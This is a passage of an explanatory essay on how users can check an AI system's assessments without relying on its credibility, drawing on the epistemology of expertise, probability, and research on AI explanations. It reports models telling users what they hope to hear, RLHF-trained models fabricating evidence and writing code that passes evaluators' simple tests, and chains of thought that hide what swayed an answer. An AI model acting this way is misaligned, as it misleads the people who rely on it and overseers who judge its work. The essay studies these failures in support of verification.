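# How to verify an AI system's assessments without relying on its own credibility

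## Why can users not tell whether an AI is an expert?

People ask AI systems for diagnoses, forecasts, proofs and opinions on whether an argument holds up. Each of these is an assessment, meaning a judgement that someone or something offers as true or well founded. Verifying an assessment independently means checking it in a way that can expose an error even if the source is mistaken or dishonest. Philosophers have studied a human version of this problem since antiquity, asking how a layperson should choose among doctors or scientists. Work on AI draws heavily on theirs, and also on computer science and auditing.

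A man whose calf has been sore and swollen since a long flight describes it to a chatbot, which diagnoses a muscle strain, gives some reasons, and advises him to rest the leg. The answer reads like something a good doctor would write. This gives the chatbot credibility, which is how believable a source seems from its manner, its reputation or its claims about itself. Expertise is a large stock of true answers in a field and the ability to reach true answers to new questions in it. The man can't tell from the answer whether the chatbot has expertise. A swollen calf after a flight can also mean a clot in a deep vein, which can kill. An ultrasound scan would usually show a clot, and its result doesn't depend on how the chatbot reached its answer, so the scan is an independent verification. He still has to trust whoever performs and interprets the scan, but he no longer has to trust the chatbot.

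### The doctor and the pretender

The problem is at least as old as Plato's *Charmides* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1927). Critias has defined temperance as a "science of science", a general knowledge of what counts as knowledge, and Socrates asks what use it would be. Suppose someone with this knowledge wants to tell a real doctor from a man who pretends to be one. He must examine what the man says and does about health and disease, because those subjects distinguish medicine from other sciences. But only another doctor has the medical knowledge to judge whether the man's words are true and his acts right. Someone who knows about knowledge in general can establish only that the man has some science or other.

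John Hardwig gave the problem its modern form. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) he defended relying on experts as the rational choice. A person who insisted on working everything out alone would end up, in a line that *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* quotes, with "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested, and therefore irrational beliefs". The price is that the layperson does not have the expert's reasons. In a second paper, *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), Hardwig extended the point to scientists, who depend on teammates whose work they cannot check, and he called such trust blind. (He first wrote "at least partially blind" and then dropped the qualifier, as Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, noticed.)

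Goldman thought this conceded too much. A novice, someone who cannot judge claims in the field from his own knowledge, may lack the expert's reasons for a conclusion and still have reasons to believe that the expert has good ones. Suppose you are sitting in a parked car with your eyes shut while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. You may well believe him until you open your eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold. You then have an excellent reason to stop believing him, even though you have learned nothing about the traffic. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* similarly objects that a good reason to think an expert has good reasons is itself evidence. The real dispute is over how often a novice can get useful evidence of this kind.

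### Goldman's novice

Goldman's novice hears two putative experts contradict each other and has to decide which one to believe before he could train in the field himself. Some philosophers, including Tyler Burge, hold that a hearer may accept whatever a speaker presents as true unless he has stronger reasons not to. That principle doesn't help the novice, because he cannot accept both claims.

Goldman defines expertise in terms of truth. An expert holds more true beliefs about the field, or fewer false ones, than the vast majority of people. The expert must also hold a substantial number of true beliefs in absolute terms, because being slightly less wrong than a badly misinformed public is not expertise. And the expert must be able to use these beliefs to answer new questions correctly. A reputed expert is merely someone many people believe fits this description.

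Goldman also allows a weak sense of "expert," in which someone may know a field's literature thoroughly, including who holds which view and on what evidence, and still be wrong on the questions the field exists to answer. A language model learns from that literature. It could accurately describe what cardiologists think about a drug but give a bad answer on whether a particular patient should take it.

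A novice struggles to judge experts because most of what they assert is esoteric, meaning that it belongs to their field and he cannot verify it from his own knowledge. Statements he can check are exoteric. An esoteric statement can become exoteric, as when an astronomer predicts an eclipse and the novice sees it on the day. Similarly, a neighbour who cannot judge a doctor's prescription can often see whether the patients recovered. Plato's argument overlooks this because Socrates assumed that testing a doctor means judging his medicine.

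Goldman lists five sources of evidence that a novice might use to judge between two experts: the arguments they give, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge them (including formal credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, examines the same sources and concludes that novices lack the expertise to use any of them properly.

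The premises of an argument are mostly esoteric, so a novice gains little from them directly. But he might notice that one speaker answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, and infer that the first knows the subject better. Goldman accepts this inference cautiously, because coaching can also produce quick and smooth replies. Levy is more skeptical, and expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts every time unless the experts are also skilled debaters.

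Agreement from other experts supports a claim only to the extent that they did not simply copy one another. Levy points out that scientists constantly and rightly defer to colleagues (a biologist accepts evolutionary theory partly on trust), so an outsider would need to know the field well to tell justified deference from herding. Relying on credentials raises the question of who certifies the certifiers, and in long-running disputes both sides have credentials. For example, Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, was an ally of the campaigners who spread doubt about climate science.

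Experts' interests are easier to see. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those paid for by drug companies. Levy does not deny that money distorts, but he objects that climate scientists also depend on grants and prestige, and that a novice cannot weigh one side's pressures against the other's. Goldman thought track records might be the best source of evidence. Levy replies that working brakes show that a car mechanic can fit new pads, but not whether the old ones needed replacing.

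Levy argues that people do use these signs, but only to extend trust they already have to new sources. Someone who starts out trusting the wrong institutions will apply the same criteria and go further wrong. This seems right for public controversies that last for decades and in which one side works hard to fake the signs. But Levy himself grants that disputes tend not to persist where the record is plain for anyone to read. The man with the swollen calf is not caught up in a public controversy, and a scan can show whether he has a clot in his leg. So even if people can't reliably judge the speaker, they may still be able to judge the answer.

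Money does not remove the difficulty of identifying an expert either. John Wentworth's essay *What Money Cannot Buy* gives an example from the smallpox outbreak of 1774. Benjamin Jesty, an English dairy farmer, knew from other farmers that cowpox protects against smallpox. He scratched the arms of his wife and two children and wiped pus from an infected cow on the scratches, and none of the three ever caught smallpox. Louis XV of France, who had Europe's most respected doctors, died of it. Wentworth argues that a royal bounty would not have saved the king, because Jesty would have turned up in a crowd of faith healers and snake-oil sellers, and the leading physicians would probably have warned against him. When outsiders cannot judge performance, offering money attracts people who claim expertise but does not show which of them have it. Paying for lessons fails for the same reason, since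 people without expertise will also offer to teach.

The example is a little overstated. A king with a few years to spare could have paid for a trial of cowpox without anyone having to recognise Jesty's talent. Wentworth himself calls clues such as a personal stake in the outcome "leaky filters at best" and recommends testing people's suggestions and collecting the data.

### What is different about an AI

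*The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (Bell, 2026) treats choosing among AI "pseudoexperts" as the counterpart of choosing among human ones. The two choices do have the same form, but the signs that Goldman's novice could rely on were already weak, and most of them are weaker for AI.

Fluency is the clearest example of a sign of expertise that is much less reliable in AI than in people. A person who can talk fluently for ten minutes about clots in deep veins, in the right vocabulary, has nearly always studied medicine, because faking it takes almost as much work as learning it. A language model writes competent prose just as easily on subjects where its answers are poor. Polished prose is therefore about as likely to come from an ignorant model as from an expert one, so it is very weak evidence of expertise. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026)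 calls such a source a "fluent, fallible partner". Tone is no better a guide. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) report in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research, that models tend towards overconfidence and often fail to separate established fact, inference, opinion and speculation.

An AI system's ability is also uneven in ways people don't expect from their experience with other people. A radiologist who reads one chest X-ray well will probably read the next one well, so people generalise from a few good answers. With a machine-learning system, success on one input can be a poor guide to performance on another that looks much the same to a human. In 2018 Tom Brown and colleagues designed a small round patch of psychedelic colours that anyone could print and put in view of a camera. Image classifiers then labelled the scene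 a toaster, even when other objects were in view and the lighting or angle changed. A person who can recognise a toaster would not make this mistake. The patch was a deliberate attack on classifiers, which are a different sort of system from chatbots, so it doesn't show how often chatbots fail. Goldman remarks that a sophisticated mathematical claim deserves more belief from a mathematics professor than from a nine-year-old, and a single model's answers may differ that much in reliability from one question to the next.

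Users also may not know which system is answering. A developer can replace the model behind a familiar product name overnight, whereas a doctor's skills change over years. A user's good impression may therefore come from a model that the product no longer uses. Marchal and colleagues propose cryptographically signed credentials that would state, among other things, an AI agent's developer, model version and main training data. Such a credential would attach a reputation to the right system, but it would not show whether the system deserved that reputation.

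Finally, human experts have something to lose. Marchal and colleagues point to institutions that support an expert's credibility, such as peer review, careers that reward truthfulness, and penalties for intellectual dishonesty. A doctor can also lose a licence. A chatbot has no career, and although its developer has a reputation and finances to protect, these depend on millions of answers, so any single answer affects them very little.

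### Can anyone answer for an opaque system?

Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, thinks the problem goes deeper than missing penalties. Her argument is about working scientists, who are not novices, which makes it more worrying for everyone else. She starts from the view, widely shared among philosophers who study scientific collaboration, that members of a large project have to trust one another because nobody can check everyone's work. On this view, trust is more than reliance, because a colleague who fabricates data betrays the team in a way that a snapped rope does not betray a climber. Only agents who can answer for what they do can be trusted in this sense. Instruments posed no problem for the theory, because there were always people who understood how they worked and could answer for them.

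Many AI systems break that chain. Koskinen explains why using the philosopher Paul Humphreys's notion of essential epistemic opacity. A process is essentially opaque to someone if, given the kind of being they are, they cannot know everything in it that bears on the result, however much they study it. If a system is opaque in this way even to its developers, no one can take informed responsibility for how it reached a particular output, and the scientist who uses it has nobody to trust. The scientist and the system might instead count as a single agent, with the human responsible for the whole, but some versions of this idea require the human to monitor the system, and Koskinen doubts that this is possible. The scientist would notice if the system labelled a seagull as a toaster but would miss a subtler mistake.

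Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, replies that human minds are opaque too. A neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease can point to plaques on the scan, describe her training and cite her past accuracy, but she cannot list everything that influenced her. If trust required a complete list, no scientist would qualify. Peters adds that developers can answer for an AI system to a degree because they choose its training data and test, correct and monitor it. A theory that excuses them because the system is opaque therefore holds them less responsible than it should.

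Koskinen anticipated the comparison with human minds. She argues that science demands a public justification that others can scrutinise, and that the quality of the mind behind a claim is not enough. This justification need not resemble the thinking that first produced the claim, but for an opaque system's output there may be no separate justification to give. Her argument is the stronger one, at least where the system's output is the only evidence. She grants in a footnote that opacity does no harm if the system merely suggests a hypothesis and people then justify it without the system's help.

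Ortmann argues in *Of opaque oracles* that relying on an AI system does not require trusting the system or its makers, and offers as a counterexample AlphaFold2, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins. Ortmann holds that scientists may rely on it if empirical tests have compellingly established its reliability for the use in question and the researchers who ran the tests deserve trust. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) answers that reliability may be enough for knowledge but not for understanding, which is also an aim of science. When a community depends on a human expert, at least one member understands the matter, and the others can question that person. Schmidt, Putora and Fijten do not accept that reliability is enough even for knowledge. In their example, a doctor has evidence that an AI system is reliable, but his belief about the case before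 him could easily have been false, so if it is true, he has been lucky.

A man who wants to know whether he has a clot can do without understanding, so Ortmann's standard is a sensible one for him to ask for, but it is hard to meet. AlphaFold2 does one narrow job, and laboratories can check its predictions by determining a protein's structure by other means. For the man using a chatbot, somebody would need to have tested this version of the model on complaints like his, described in the words patients use. He would also need some reason to trust whoever did the testing.

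### Not knowing and not saying

If the diagnosis of muscle strain is wrong, the error could come from either of two failures that look the same on the screen. The model's training may have left it unable to connect the flight with the swelling. Or the model may have been able to reach the right diagnosis but given another answer, because its training had rewarded replies that please people and the man had typed that he hoped it was only a strain.

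*Contextual Trust* (2023) describes Hardwig's 1991 account, in which someone who takes an expert's word is judging both her moral character, meaning her truthfulness, and her epistemic character, which covers competence, conscientiousness and adequate self-assessment. An AI system is competent if it can reach the true answer, and honest if its output matches the answer that its internal computations support. Neither test requires a view on whether the system has a mind. Self-assessment is a common source of confusion, because a confident error looks like a lie but may not be one. Marchal and colleagues report that models are frequently inaccurate about the limits of their own knowledge, and such a model can honestly give a wrong answer with confidence.

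Doubts about a model's competence and doubts about its honesty call for different checks. Questions with known answers measure competence, provided the model gives its best answer during the test. If it might not, a low score doesn't prove that it lacks the knowledge, and a high score doesn't guarantee equally good answers to questions nobody can mark. Making a model more honest doesn't give it knowledge it lacks, so it will still make sincere mistakes. Detecting dishonesty requires comparing the model's answer with something else, such as its answer to the same question from a user who hopes for a different answer, or evidence from inside the model about what it represents as true.

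An ultrasound would show that the diagnosis was wrong, but not whether the AI lacked medical knowledge or was telling the man with the swollen calf what he wanted to hear. He doesn't need to know which, but the developer does, in order to protect later patients who don't get a scan. More medical training data might fix the AI's ignorance, but it would not fix a habit of pleasing people.

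## Why can the AI's own word or explanation not settle it?

The man with the swollen calf could ask the chatbot whether he can rely on it. Suppose it replies that it has broad medical knowledge and is confident of the diagnosis. This should hardly change his mind, because an unreliable chatbot would very probably have given the same reply. An observation supports a hypothesis only to the extent that it is more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second, and an observation with a ratio close to 1 is nearly worthless as evidence.

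An assessor (whoever or whatever produces an assessment) gives little evidence of its reliability by saying it is reliable, as some invented numbers show. Suppose 300 of 1,000 assessors are reliable, so someone who picks one at random has a 30% chance of getting a reliable one. If asked, 99% of the reliable assessors and 95% of the unreliable ones will say they are reliable. That is 297 reliable and 665 unreliable assessors, so hearing this answer raises the probability only to 297 out of 962, or about 31%. Now suppose an outsider tests all 1,000, and 95% of the reliable assessors pass but only 20% of the unreliable ones do. Then 285 reliable and 140 unreliable assessors pass, so a pass raises the probability from 30% to 285 out of 425, or about 67%.

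The same sum is shorter in odds:

odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio

The man starts with odds of 3 to 7. The assessor's claim about itself has a likelihood ratio of 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, while a pass on the test has one of 0.95/0.20, or 4.75. It would take about 38 independent assurances to match one pass on this fairly lenient test, and a chatbot that repeats itself does not supply independent assurances.

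The man should take a chatbot's warnings about itself more seriously than its assurances, at least if it doesn't attach the same warning to everything. On the same numbers, only 3 reliable assessors and 35 unreliable ones would decline to vouch for themselves, so a refusal would lower his probability that the chatbot is reliable from 30% to about 8%. A model's stated confidence in different answers is also useful if it rises and falls with the model's accuracy, but only a comparison with known outcomes can show whether it does.

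### A model that marks its own answers

Suppose a user asks a model 100 medical questions, has it mark its own answers, and gets back a score of 100 out of 100. The marks came from the same source as the answers, so if the model wrongly believes that a drug is safe in pregnancy, it will give that answer and then mark it correct. A reliable model would almost certainly score 100, but so would an unreliable one that marked its answers by the beliefs that produced them. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1, which means the score doesn't help the user tell which kind of model it is.

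The philosopher William Alston called arguments of this kind epistemically circular. A person can accept the premises only by relying on the source, even though the conclusion that the source is reliable is not itself a premise, as it would be in an ordinary circular argument. Alston's main example was sense perception, since anyone who checks his eyesight against the world has to look at the world. He thought that such an argument could still justify its conclusion if the source was in fact reliable. That is little help to someone trying to find out whether it is, because a believer in crystal balls can offer a defence of the same form.

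Jonathan Vogel illustrated the problem in 2000 with a driver who has never checked whether her fuel gauge is accurate. She looks at it, reads "full", and believes that the tank is full. She also knows what the gauge reads, so she concludes that it was right this time. After doing this many times, she infers that the gauge is reliable, though she has never looked in the tank. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. Vogel used it against the theory that a belief counts as knowledge whenever a reliable process produces it, because on that theory each of her steps seems legitimate. Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem affects any theory on which a source can give people knowledge before they know that it is reliable.

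Philosophers still disagree about which step to reject. Whichever it is, the problem with the model's perfect score is that the procedure could not have exposed an error the model consistently makes.

### When self-checking helps

Some errors vary from run to run. A model working out a drug dose from a patient's weight might multiply correctly only four times out of five. In a method called self-consistency, a developer or user runs the same question several times and takes the most frequent answer. If each run independently has a 20% chance of an error, three or more of five runs will go wrong only about 6% of the time. The chance that the most frequent answer is wrong is lower still if the errors lead to different wrong answers, because these split the vote.

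The same method doesn't correct errors the model learned in training. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that every sample then reproduces the mistake, and that self-evaluation can even amplify a systematic bias. If training has taught a model to link calf pain firmly to muscle strain, all five runs will diagnose strain, and their agreement will look reassuring. Liu and colleagues also cite research from 2024 in which asking models to correct their own reasoning often made their answers worse, and the apparent improvements disappeared without outside feedback. Those models were much weaker than today's. A stronger model will make fewer errors and catch more of its slips, but it still can't catch a false belief that it uses both to answer and to check its answer.

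A model checks its own work better when it uses information it didn't have when it first answered. If it runs a program it has just written, or looks up a dose in a formulary, it may find a mistake that rereading would have missed. The evidence then comes from the program's output or the formulary, and the user can run the program or look up the dose directly.

### Does testimony deserve trust by default?

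All this may seem too demanding. People accept directions from strangers without testing them first, and would know very little if they never trusted others in this way. Tyler Burge tries to explain why this is reasonable with the principle that hearers may believe speakers by default, which he insists does not rest on experience of speakers being right. Richard Foley's version distinguishes two kinds of authority. A speaker has derivative authority if the hearer has reasons to think the speaker is well placed to know, and fundamental authority if the hearer may give the speaker's opinion some weight without such reasons. Foley holds that everyone has some fundamental authority.

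Goldman suspects that these philosophers adopted their principles because they feared that nobody has observed enough to infer that testimony is generally true. He suggests that even a small child may have observed enough. The first reports a child hears are about things like the furry cat or the toy under the piano, and the child can see that the speaker is looking at them. So the child learns early that people mostly talk about things they are in a position to know. Goldman doesn't press this suggestion, and he leaves the general theory of testimony open. He replies to Burge and Foley that facts about a speaker can strengthen or defeat whatever trust the speaker starts with. For example, a juror who didn't see a crime can still learn whether a witness was at the scene and how good her eyesight is.

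If trust in people rests on evidence of that sort, it doesn't carry over to a chatbot, which has no gaze to follow. If it rests on a principle like Burge's, perhaps a chatbot deserves it too. But the user already has a reason for doubt, similar to the discovery of the blindfold in Goldman's parked-car example, because he knows that models give wrong answers in the same confident tone as right ones.

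Even for those who accept default trust, it only sets the probability from which the user starts. If someone is 90% sure that a chatbot is reliable, its claim to be reliable should raise that only to 90.4%. A high starting probability may be sensible for a recipe, but it doesn't make the chatbot's word any more useful for telling reliable systems from unreliable ones. The man needs to be able to tell them apart because he could have a clot rather than a strain.

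### What explanations do to the people who read them

An explanation seems to offer more than an assurance because it gives reasons. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether those reasons help people who cannot solve the problem themselves. They gave 125 high-school graduates eight problems each in mathematics, physics or chemistry from an Indian engineering entrance exam. DeepSeek R1 had answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned a 25-cent bonus for each correct judgement.

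The researchers randomly split the participants into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answer. Each of the others also saw either the model's full written reasoning, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was correct, or arguments both for and against the answer. A different model wrote the arguments after the first had answered. The last column below is the second column minus the third, which measures how well each group told right answers from wrong ones.

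| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people accepted about half of the wrong answers or more under every condition. The researchers conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only the two-sided explanation improves their judgement, but their data support a weaker conclusion. People who saw the full reasoning separated right from wrong answers just as well as those who saw both sides. The share of accepted answers that were wrong, which the paper calls "false trust", was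 highest in the group with no explanation (47.3%) and lowest in the two-sided group (40.9%). Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a gap of seven points between two groups could easily be chance.

In 83% of cases, participants said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, even though the model that wrote the argument had not produced the answer. They said the same of DeepSeek R1's actual reasoning in 56.5% of cases. When they found R1's reasoning helpful, they accepted the answer more often (86.7% of the time, compared with 35.6% when they found it unhelpful) but judged it correctly less often (55.8% compared with 66.7%).

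Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, studied explanations written to persuade. Each of their 205 participants saw 40 questions from a standard benchmark, each with an answer and a short explanation that a language model wrote in a prescribed style. Ten answers were right and thirty were wrong. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and said what it was based on. In roughly two thirds of cases they named the explanation, and in those cases trust averaged 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

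That near-tie comes from a selected part of the data. People who noticed a mistake from their own knowledge would probably name that knowledge as the basis of their rating, which would exclude them from the comparison. Among ratings that people based on what they already knew, wrong answers averaged 4.47 and right ones 5.76. Across all trials, participants trusted right answers more by about 0.37 points. They had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but it depended on having something to compare the explanation with. On easy questions they trusted right answers far more (4.98 against 3.69), while on hard questions they trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones.

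The subject also mattered. Wrong answers scored a full point lower than right ones in mathematics and logic, but higher than right ones in biology, medicine and health (5.10 against 4.76). Fan and colleagues also found that citations and statistics in a neutral tone were the most persuasive and flattery was less so, which means the most effective bad explanations read like an expert's. A medical question from someone with no medical training, such as the one about the swollen calf, is close to the worst case.

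### Training for approval

Training may make an AI's wrong explanations persuasive without anyone intending it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect people's ratings of a model's outputs, train a second model (the reward model) to predict those ratings, and then adjust the first model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. If raters sometimes approve of wrong answers that sound right, the training rewards the model for producing such answers.

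In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Then 35 paid evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program. Training raised the evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the outputs were correct. The share of wrong answers about passages that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. For incorrect programs, it rose by 18.3 points. The trained models invented or cherry-picked evidence, and wrote code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests an evaluator was likely to try.

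The study became a standard citation for the danger, but its set-up had serious flaws. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the training software had cut the passages so short that about 86 to 88% of the questions were unanswerable from what remained. The reward model was given none of the passage. Since neither it nor the model being trained had much information about the correct answers, training could reward little except plausible argument. Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three settings with the full passages, a newer model and some smaller changes, and accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the programming task, where the software had also truncated about a third of the prompts.

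So the 2024 figures are not a good estimate of what ordinary training does. Chandna and colleagues accept the general risk, and say that optimising for users' feedback has already led production systems to mislead people. Their correction also suggests that the risk is greatest when the model cannot find the right answer and the reward cannot reflect it. In that situation, training on approval taught the model to be convincing, whereas it taught the model to be right when both were possible. A thumbs-up from a user who cannot judge the answer rewards the model for being convincing.

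### Does the written reasoning show what drove the answer?

Many current models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If this reasoning is a faithful record of how the model reached its answer, a reader can at least look for the bad step. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) counts a chain of thought as faithful only if, among other things, it discloses every critical cause of the answer, and warns that a chain of thought can be persuasive even when it does not.

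Researchers usually test whether a model explains its reasoning honestly by asking a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint, such as "I think the answer is C" or an apparent leaked answer key. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and an honest explanation should mention it. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested six kinds of hint and found that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, applied the same six kinds to 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The rate of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. It was low, at 53.9%, for hints that appealed to the user's own opinion, which is the kind a man gives when he says he hopes it is only a strain.

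Young also found a gap between the reasoning and the final answer. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning passages but only about 28.6% of the final answers, so a user who reads only the answer would usually miss the acknowledgement. These percentages are rough, because in Young's earlier work three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

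How much a reader can infer from a model's silence about an influence depends on how often swayed models admit it. Suppose there is an even chance that the man's remark swayed the model, and that a model never reports an influence that wasn't there. If swayed models admit it 90% of the time, finding no admission lowers the probability from 50% to about 9%. If they admit it 40% of the time, the probability falls only to about 38%. The user would need to know which kind of model he has, and he can't learn that from its reasoning. An admission is informative with either kind, which is one reason developers may find it worthwhile to monitor reasoning they know is incomplete.

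A model may leave a hint out of its written reasoning for more innocent reasons. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes recent work suggesting that the model may only have had too little room to write everything down. The tests may also use questions that are too easy. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer, and can otherwise be "performative", continuing long after the model has settled on a reply. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also links the causal role of written reasoning to the difficulty of the task. On this evidence, a long calculation is probably a more trustworthy record of the model's reasoning than three sentences justifying a routine diagnosis.

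*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a different standard: an explanation is faithful if it helps an observer predict how the model will answer similar questions. By that standard, models' explanations of themselves do carry information, which is evidence against the view that they are mere decoration. But an observer who can predict a model's answers may still not know whether they are true, and an explanation can faithfully describe a bad inference that leads to a wrong diagnosis.

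### Can a model report its own internal states?

Asking a model what it "really" concluded, apart from its written reasoning, would work only if the model can introspect, meaning that it can detect its own internal states and report them accurately. The best-known evidence comes from Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, who added the internal activity pattern for a concept to a running model and asked whether it noticed anything. According to *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 could often detect that something unusual had happened and name the concept.

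Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, think that this shows less than it seems to. In Lindsey's design, "someone altered my internal activity" and "something is odd" are true on exactly the same trials, so correct reports can't show which of the two the model detects. They added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept and nobody touched its internal activity. Four open models often reported tampering there too, even with explicit instructions to tell the cases apart. (The Claude models were not open to outsiders for this kind of experiment, so the result may not hold for them.)

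Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' internal states. A simple classifier that saw only the input words predicted them as well or better. The models could therefore have succeeded without any access to their own workings, much as a person might guess his blood pressure because he knows he has just run upstairs.

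Other results are more favourable. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) altered a model's internal states while keeping the visible text fixed, and found that the model's reports changed accordingly, which supports a causal link from state to report. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained models on a task that gave them hidden preferences among options. With enough training, some models described those preferences accurately without being trained to do so. To distinguish these models from the others, the researchers compared the parts of the network involved in deciding with those involved in reporting, and found more overlap in the accurate models.

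*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence on privileged access mixed, which seems fair. It cites experiments by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which people, too, confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) is more negative and considers models' explanations of themselves unlikely to reflect genuine introspection. Either way, a user needs grounds for believing a self-report other than the report itself. Comparing the report with the model's behaviour can supply them. Atkinson and colleagues found that examining the network can too, at least in their restricted setting. Probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property such as truth from a model's internal activity, might also supply them.

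Even perfect introspection would bear only on honesty, and an honest model can still be wrong about the man's calf.

### Explanations that give the reader something to check

Because of problems like these, *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) recommends actively discouraging people from asking models for reasons. It argues that displayed reasoning encourages people to see the system as a mind with superior knowledge and to defer to it. The recommendation would be sound if explanations only reassured people, but they also break an answer into smaller claims, and readers may be able to check one of those even when they can't check the answer itself.

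In the study of exam problems, one problem asked for the value of an integral, and the model correctly answered π²/4 − 2. The argument against this answer included the fact that a sign error in one step, taking an integral to be −1 when it is 1, would produce π²/4 + 2, another of the options. A reader who could not have solved the whole problem might still be able to work out that step, and could then check the argument without trusting its source.

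Explanations of a model's behaviour can be tested. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, describe a model that was asked about a short piece of code and, in 26 of 30 attempts, misstated the range of numbers a function could return. The proposed explanation was that the names of the function's inputs, "max" and "min", were misleading. To test this, the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", and the model made the mistake once in 30 attempts. They treat the measured effects of such edits as their evidence, not the explanations, which they say are often compelling but probably wrong or incomplete in many cases.

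The man can use the chatbot's explanation to find things to check. Suppose the chatbot attributes the strain to lifting a heavy suitcase into the overhead locker. He knows that he checked his suitcase in and carried only a book, so he has a reason to doubt the diagnosis, and he needed no medical knowledge to find it. If everything in the explanation matches what he remembers, he has learned little, because a plausible wrong diagnosis would match it too. A more useful explanation would mention the possibility of a clot and the ultrasound scan that could reveal it. He could then ask a doctor for the scan, whether or not he believed the rest.

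## When can an answer be checked without trusting its source?

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether 8,051 is prime, meaning divisible only by 1 and itself. A person trying primes in order by hand would have to rule out 22 of them before finding that 83 divides it. But if the chatbot replies that 8,051 is 83 times 97, the person can check the answer with one multiplication, regardless of where the factors came from. The factors are a certificate, which is extra information supplied with an answer that lets someone check it with little skill or effort.

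A pair of factors can only support the answer "not prime". Proving that a number is prime takes a different certificate, and Vaughan Pratt showed in 1975 that every prime has a short one. For 97, it consists of the number 5 and the factorization 96 = 2×2×2×2×2×3. The person checking uses seven multiplications to work out powers of 5, keeping only the remainder after division by 97. The 96th power leaves 1. Dividing 96 by its prime factors, 2 and 3, gives 48 and 32, and those powers leave 96 and 35. Since neither leaves 1, the powers run through 96 different remainders before they repeat. If 97 had a smaller factor other than 1, that factor could never appear among the remainders, so there would be fewer than 96.

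Medical tests can be similarly lopsided. An ultrasound that shows a clot in the man's leg confirms the diagnosis, but a clear scan doesn't always rule one out, because some scans examine only the thigh and knee. Doctors may repeat these scans a week later in case a clot in the calf has spread upwards.

Ross McConnell and colleagues surveyed certifying algorithms in 2011. These programs supply every answer with a certificate that the user can check. Suppose a program seats wedding guests at two tables so that no two who have quarrelled sit together. If it produces a plan, the host can check that each quarrelling pair is separated. If it reports that no plan exists, it must produce a ring with an odd number of guests, each of whom has quarrelled with the next. Guests around the ring would have to alternate between the two tables, which is impossible with an odd number. A host who makes these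 checks will catch any wrong answer, even if the program has bugs.

Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin gave this division of labour its standard mathematical form. As *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) describes it, a prover with enormous computing time writes a certificate of limited length, and a verifier with far less time reads it and decides whether to accept it. The survey compares this to reading a proof in a book.

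### Proofs that a computer can check

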